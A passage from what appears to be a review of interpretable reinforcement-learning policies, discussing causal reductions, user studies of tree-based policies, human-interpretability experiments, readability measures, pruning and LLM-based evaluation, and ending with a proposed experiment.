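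They also suggest a way to spot the problem, which they tested by moving the activity to many points in the plane of those two directions and recording the output at each. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, ordinary inputs already lay in the region that produces their output. For parasite features, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular one changed the output. A similar check on a policy would show whether a supposed "low oxygen" feature is active when the submarine surfaces normally, or only makes it surface after a swap.

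### A limited non-linear summary of a policy

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, take a middle way. They allow non-linear functions but fix their form in advance, as methods that search for short formulas do. Their aim is to explain why a trained policy's episodes go well or badly:

1. They run the policy many times and add a small random shift to every action before it takes effect.
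2. One function summarises all the states and actions of an episode in a single number, Z. Another summarises the shifts.
3. They train both functions so that the shifts affect Z and the return as a simple model predicts. In this model, the return is a linear function of Z plus noise.

For the policies they studied, Z is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature at each time step. Each curve is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions with fixed centres and widths, so training only has to find the weights. A reader can view the curves as one heat map per feature, with time along one axis and the feature's value along the other. Like any additive model, this form cannot represent how one feature changes the effect of another.

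On the pendulum task, the heat maps showed that one policy got higher returns swinging clockwise from the bottom right than counterclockwise from the bottom left, although the task is symmetrical. A second policy often let the pendulum tip over after it reached the top and then had to swing it all the way round. The summary of the shifts correctly indicated that more torque in the negative direction near the end would help.

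They also studied a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. Returns were lower when the arm swung forward too early, and when the ball bounced close to the net or travelled towards the outer edge of the table. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with the findings about the ball.

Kekić and colleagues prove that if a summary matches the simple model exactly, it is unique up to multiplying by a constant and adding another. The proof requires additive noise in the states and actions, independent of the noise in the rewards. The noise must also have a suitable distribution, such as a normal one, and Z must affect the return. The summary does not have to be built from bell-shaped curves, and ordinary neural networks also found the correct summary on ten artificial systems that met the conditions. The uniqueness therefore comes from the shifts and the simple model, while the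 restricted curves make the summary readable.

The guarantee does not fully cover the policies the paper explains. It assumes that the match holds for shifts to every state and action variable, but the experiments shifted only the actions. The standard pendulum simulator also adds no noise to the motion, and the paper proves that exact summaries exist only for a narrow family of systems. A different summary might therefore fit about as well on real tasks, so separate checks such as the missed balls are important.

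The method also differs from the swap test in that it identifies which states and actions affect the return, but not which features the policy network computes or how it uses them.

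## Whether people can follow layered policies

Researchers usually call a policy readable because of its form, without asking anyone to read it. But two studies of policies from earlier sections had people work out by hand what a policy would do, which tests whether the policy is simulatable in Lipton's sense.

### Working out a car's next move

Paleja and colleagues asked 34 people to calculate the outputs of driving policies for the I-94 highway or the multi-lane ring. Each person worked with three policies: a control tree, a text version of a control tree with one paragraph for each leaf, and a neural network. For each policy, they received three sets of input values and had to calculate two outputs per set, acceleration and lane change, so the highest possible score for a policy was six.

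Participants got more answers right with the tree than with the network. They were also faster with the tree and the text than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire. The results were similar for both roads, and the tree and the text did not differ significantly.

The difference in speed comes from the amount of arithmetic involved. Even the smallest network that Paleja and colleagues trained for I-94 takes about 40 multiplications per decision, while a tree with four leaves and two features per formula takes two comparisons and four multiplications.

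Two of the researchers' predictions failed. They expected people to improve with practice, especially on the tree, but scores were highest and times shortest on the first attempt. People may have got tired, or the first questions may have been easier because there were fewer cars at the start of an episode. The researchers also expected a picture of the traffic to help, but people who saw one scored slightly lower on all three policies and gave slightly lower ratings. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the tree and the text were already clear enough, so the picture only added work. Another explanation is that the task requires no knowledge of traffic, since a person can check whether one number is larger than another without knowing that the first is the distance to the car ahead.

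A control tree has two layers, a gate and a set of formulas, so this study is the closest anyone has come to testing a layered policy on people. But it compared the tree with a network, not with shallower or deeper trees. Paleja and colleagues write that it is still unclear how tree depth, formula length and interpretability are related. They add that an output such as a steering angle may mean little to a user without further processing.

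### Tracing a tree over unnamed features

Qian and colleagues tested 50 people on a tree copied from a Ms. Pac-Man agent. Participants saw four game states with their feature values and had to find the tree's action for each. In one state, feature 2 was 6,187.522, feature 4 was 765.015 and feature 12 was 6,892.513. The researchers recorded participants' answers, the time they took and their trust in the tree, rated from 1 to 5.

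These values don't fit the tree in the same paper, which tests F13, F7 and F11 against thresholds of about 20 or less. They fit an older tree from Qian and Zhao's (2025) *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, which reports a study of the same design with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. The older tree checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,305, and then whether feature 2 is at most 6,695. The state above passes all three tests, so the answer is action 7. The later study therefore probably used the older tree, which Qian and Zhao had fitted to only 36 states. If so, its results are little evidence about the newer tree.

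With either tree, getting all four questions right shows only that a participant can compare numbers, which doesn't require knowing that the numbers came from a game. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust", but they had no other model to compare the tree with. They planned to show people clips of both the original agent and the tree playing, but they report trust ratings only for the tree. A high rating would be hard to interpret anyway, because a tree over unnamed features doesn't help a reader tell a good agent from a bad one.

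Marton and colleagues showed better evidence of understanding when they read their lava agent's tree and predicted that the agent would get stuck if the goal moved. To predict this, they had to know what the features meant and how the agent's choices would combine over an episode. Participants in the two user studies did not have to make any prediction like this.

### What slows readers down

The best evidence about layers comes from outside reinforcement learning. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long over an answer. The participants read short sets of rules for recommending either food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from general knowledge.

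Some rule sets used intermediate concepts. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of a line that defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing". Later rules can then use "windy". The alternative is to write out "checking the news or coughing" in each rule that needs it.

The researchers varied one or two properties of the rules at a time and measured how long people took to answer correctly. The table gives the estimated extra time in seconds.

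| Change | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Concepts defined under a name, not written out in the rules | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Each condition repeated once more | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Adding one concept therefore slowed people about as much as adding five or six lines. Adding concepts and naming them had statistically significant effects on time for both food and medicine. The effects of lines and recommended items were significant for only one of the two, and repetition had no significant effect for either. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed.

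Some questions asked what the rules would recommend, and others asked whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien were different. The second type took 9 to 21 seconds longer, and people got more of them wrong. Anyone checking a policy will often need to ask this harder type, such as whether the submarine would still surface if it had more oxygen.

### What this means for learned features

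A named concept is like a learned feature in a cascade, and writing the concept out in each rule is like reducing the cascade to a single oblique tree. Lage and colleagues expected named concepts to be faster because they break the reasoning into smaller steps, but people did better with fewer, longer lines. This may be because people have to look up a named concept's definition and then find their way back. If the same holds for policies, a cascade could take longer to follow than the larger tree it replaces, at least for a single decision.

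This result may not apply directly to policies. Each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, so naming it saved little space. Naming a feature that seven tests share would save more. Each question also involved a new alien with new rules, so nobody had time to get used to a concept, while an engineer who works with one lander for months has to learn "angle-to-do" only once.

The experiment also used deliberately unhelpful names, since coughing has nothing to do with wind. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues, who found that people sometimes work through a program faster if they can recognise its intermediate concepts. This suggests that a level of hierarchy might help if its outputs are familiar quantities and slow readers down if they are not.

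Finally, the concepts were simple combinations of yes-or-no facts. The feature leaves of a lunar-lander cascade contain sums of eight weighted inputs, and calculating one by hand would probably take much longer than six seconds. People may not like weighted sums even inside a single tree. Lage and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Hayete and Bienkowska, who found that people preferred trees without oblique tests. But a preference for one kind of test doesn't settle whether 31 oblique tests are harder to read than a tree with more than 1,300 leaves, which is roughly the choice on lunar lander.

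These results also affect how to read the rule counts for NEXUS. Emunds and colleagues leave a user study for later, but argue that two to four rules are well within human working memory, which they say holds seven items, plus or minus two. But the four rules for Seaquest rely on four named conditions, such as "enemy close by", each defined elsewhere in the code. A reader who has to look up how close an enemy must be is in the same position as someone looking up "windy". The seven-item limit comes from the psychologist George Miller, and a complex unit can count as one item if the person already knows it. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to most people, but three to someone who recognises the agencies. Whether "enemy close by" counts as one item likewise depends on whether the reader already knows its definition.

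### Measures that need no readers

Kohler and colleagues measure the running time and file size of policies written out as plain programs, because standard software hides some of a policy's work. For example, a single command may compute a whole network layer, which takes thousands of multiplications. The plain program shows every multiplication, so its running time roughly reflects how many steps a person would have to take, and its file size reflects how much they would have to read.

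User studies support the common belief that ordinary trees are easier to interpret than linear rules, oblique trees and networks. Rankings by running time and by file size don't always match this one or each other. The type of policy that best balances size, speed and return also varies by task.

Kohler and colleagues did not test hierarchical policies, but the two measures, size and running time, can conflict for those policies too. The lunar-lander cascade with four features has fewer parameters than a soft tree of the same total depth but takes more multiplications per decision, so it is easier to read when measured by size but harder when measured by running time. People in Lage and colleagues' experiments were slower when they had to look up definitions, which suggests that running time may be the better guide for someone checking one decision. Size may matter more for someone who wants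 to learn the whole policy.

Ringer and Tokic count leaves, and their method shows how far pruning can reduce that number. It runs the tree, counts how often the agent uses each node and removes the least-used nodes in batches. It then measures the return again. If the return has dropped too far, it restores the batch, splits it in half and tries removing each half separately. This produces a record of every accepted cut and its effect on the return.

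In lunar lander with continuous actions, the tree started with 1,024 leaves and an average return of 236.5. The return was 137.9 with 116 leaves but 206.4 with 32, above the 200 that counts as solving the task. The standard deviations were between 91 and 164 at these sizes, so part of this recovery may be chance. Still, the tree with 32 leaves did nearly as well as the original.

A tree with 32 leaves is less to read than one with 1,024, but the leaf count doesn't determine how long a decision takes to trace. Every path in a 32-leaf tree has five tests if the tree is balanced, but the longest path has 31 if each test splits off only one leaf. Pruning by use removes the rules for rare situations first, and those may be the rules a safety inspector cares about most. The check on the return will keep a rule that prevents a crash only if the situation it covers comes up in the test episodes.

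Leaf counts are even less reliable when features are non-linear. Dhebar and colleagues misread their own cart-pole tree, although it has only one test and two leaves. Ringer and Tokic call for user studies to test which measures match what people find understandable.

### Language models as readers

A language model can read thousands of policies cheaply, and *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) uses this for a test of programs in three steps:

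1. One model reads the program and a description of its programming language, and explains the program in ordinary words.
2. A second model sees only the explanation and the description of the language, and writes a new program from them.
3. The computer compares how the two programs behave, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

For a set of n programs, the score is the average

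(1/n) Σ B(π, π′)

where π is an original program, π′ is its reconstruction and B measures how similarly they behave. The first model also has to obey a set of constraints. Without any, it could recite the program line by line, and the second model could copy it out again with no understanding of what it is for.

"Walk around the room and mark every corner" is a good summary of the Karel program that puts a marker in each corner of a room, but it doesn't mention that Karel needs a wall to its right at the start. The second model might write a program that first walks to a wall, or one that goes around the other way. Both could leave markers in the right places while taking different actions from the original. If B compares actions step by step, a helpful summary may get a lower score than a tedious list of moves.

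The test is stricter than asking a model to rate a policy from 1 to 5, as Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did, because the explanation has to contain enough information to rebuild the behavior. It also covers the whole program instead of one decision. But a language model doesn't get tired or lose its place, so what slowed people down in Lage and colleagues' experiments may hardly affect it. Models have also improved greatly since 2023, so the same program could get a higher score today without being any easier for a person to read. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same models.

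### A study that would fill the gap

No study seems to have shown people the same policy with different numbers of levels, or with linear features in one version and non-linear features in another. In Paleja and colleagues' comparison with a network, the size, form and features all differ at once. Lage and colleagues varied the number of concepts on its own, but their rules don't control anything over time and contain no numerical features.

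For levels, a fair comparison needs policies that always act the same and differ only in how they are written. Linear cascades make this possible. Take two feature trees with one test each, followed by a decision tree with three tests. Merging the second feature tree with the decision tree gives a version with two levels, and merging everything gives a single oblique tree:

| Levels | Tests in total | Sets of feature formulas to look up |
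|---|---|---|
| Three | 5 | 4 |
| Two | 8 | 2 |
| One | 15 | 0 |

All three versions choose the same action in every state, so any difference in how well people understand them must come from the layout.

An experiment on the features could use the braking rule. One group would see d < v²/10, a second would see the rescaled version, d̂ < v̂² − 2v̂ + 2, and a third would see the four sloping lines that match the curve to within a metre. A fourth would see a test on an unnamed network output that computes the same quantity as the formula. Comparing the first two groups would show how much a familiar form helps, since their rules are equivalent and both non-linear. Comparing the first and third would show whether people prefer one curve or several lines.

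After tracing a decision, participants should also predict the policy's action from a picture of a new situation, without calculating. They should then say what would have to change for the policy to act differently, and find a fault that the researchers have planted in one module, such as a reversed sign. Another group should see only recordings of the agent. If this group predicts the agent's actions just as well, reading the policy did not help with prediction.

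Each person should work with one policy for long enough to learn its features, because Lage and colleagues' participants never had that chance. With one yes-or-no question per person, researchers would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 70 to 85 per cent. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number.

Planted faults are harder to find when a network computes the feature. A wrong number in v²/10 is visible in the formula, but a fault in the network appears only when someone tries the right inputs. Participants given the network would need a way to enter speeds and distances and see its output, and the time they spend doing so should count as time spent reading the policy.
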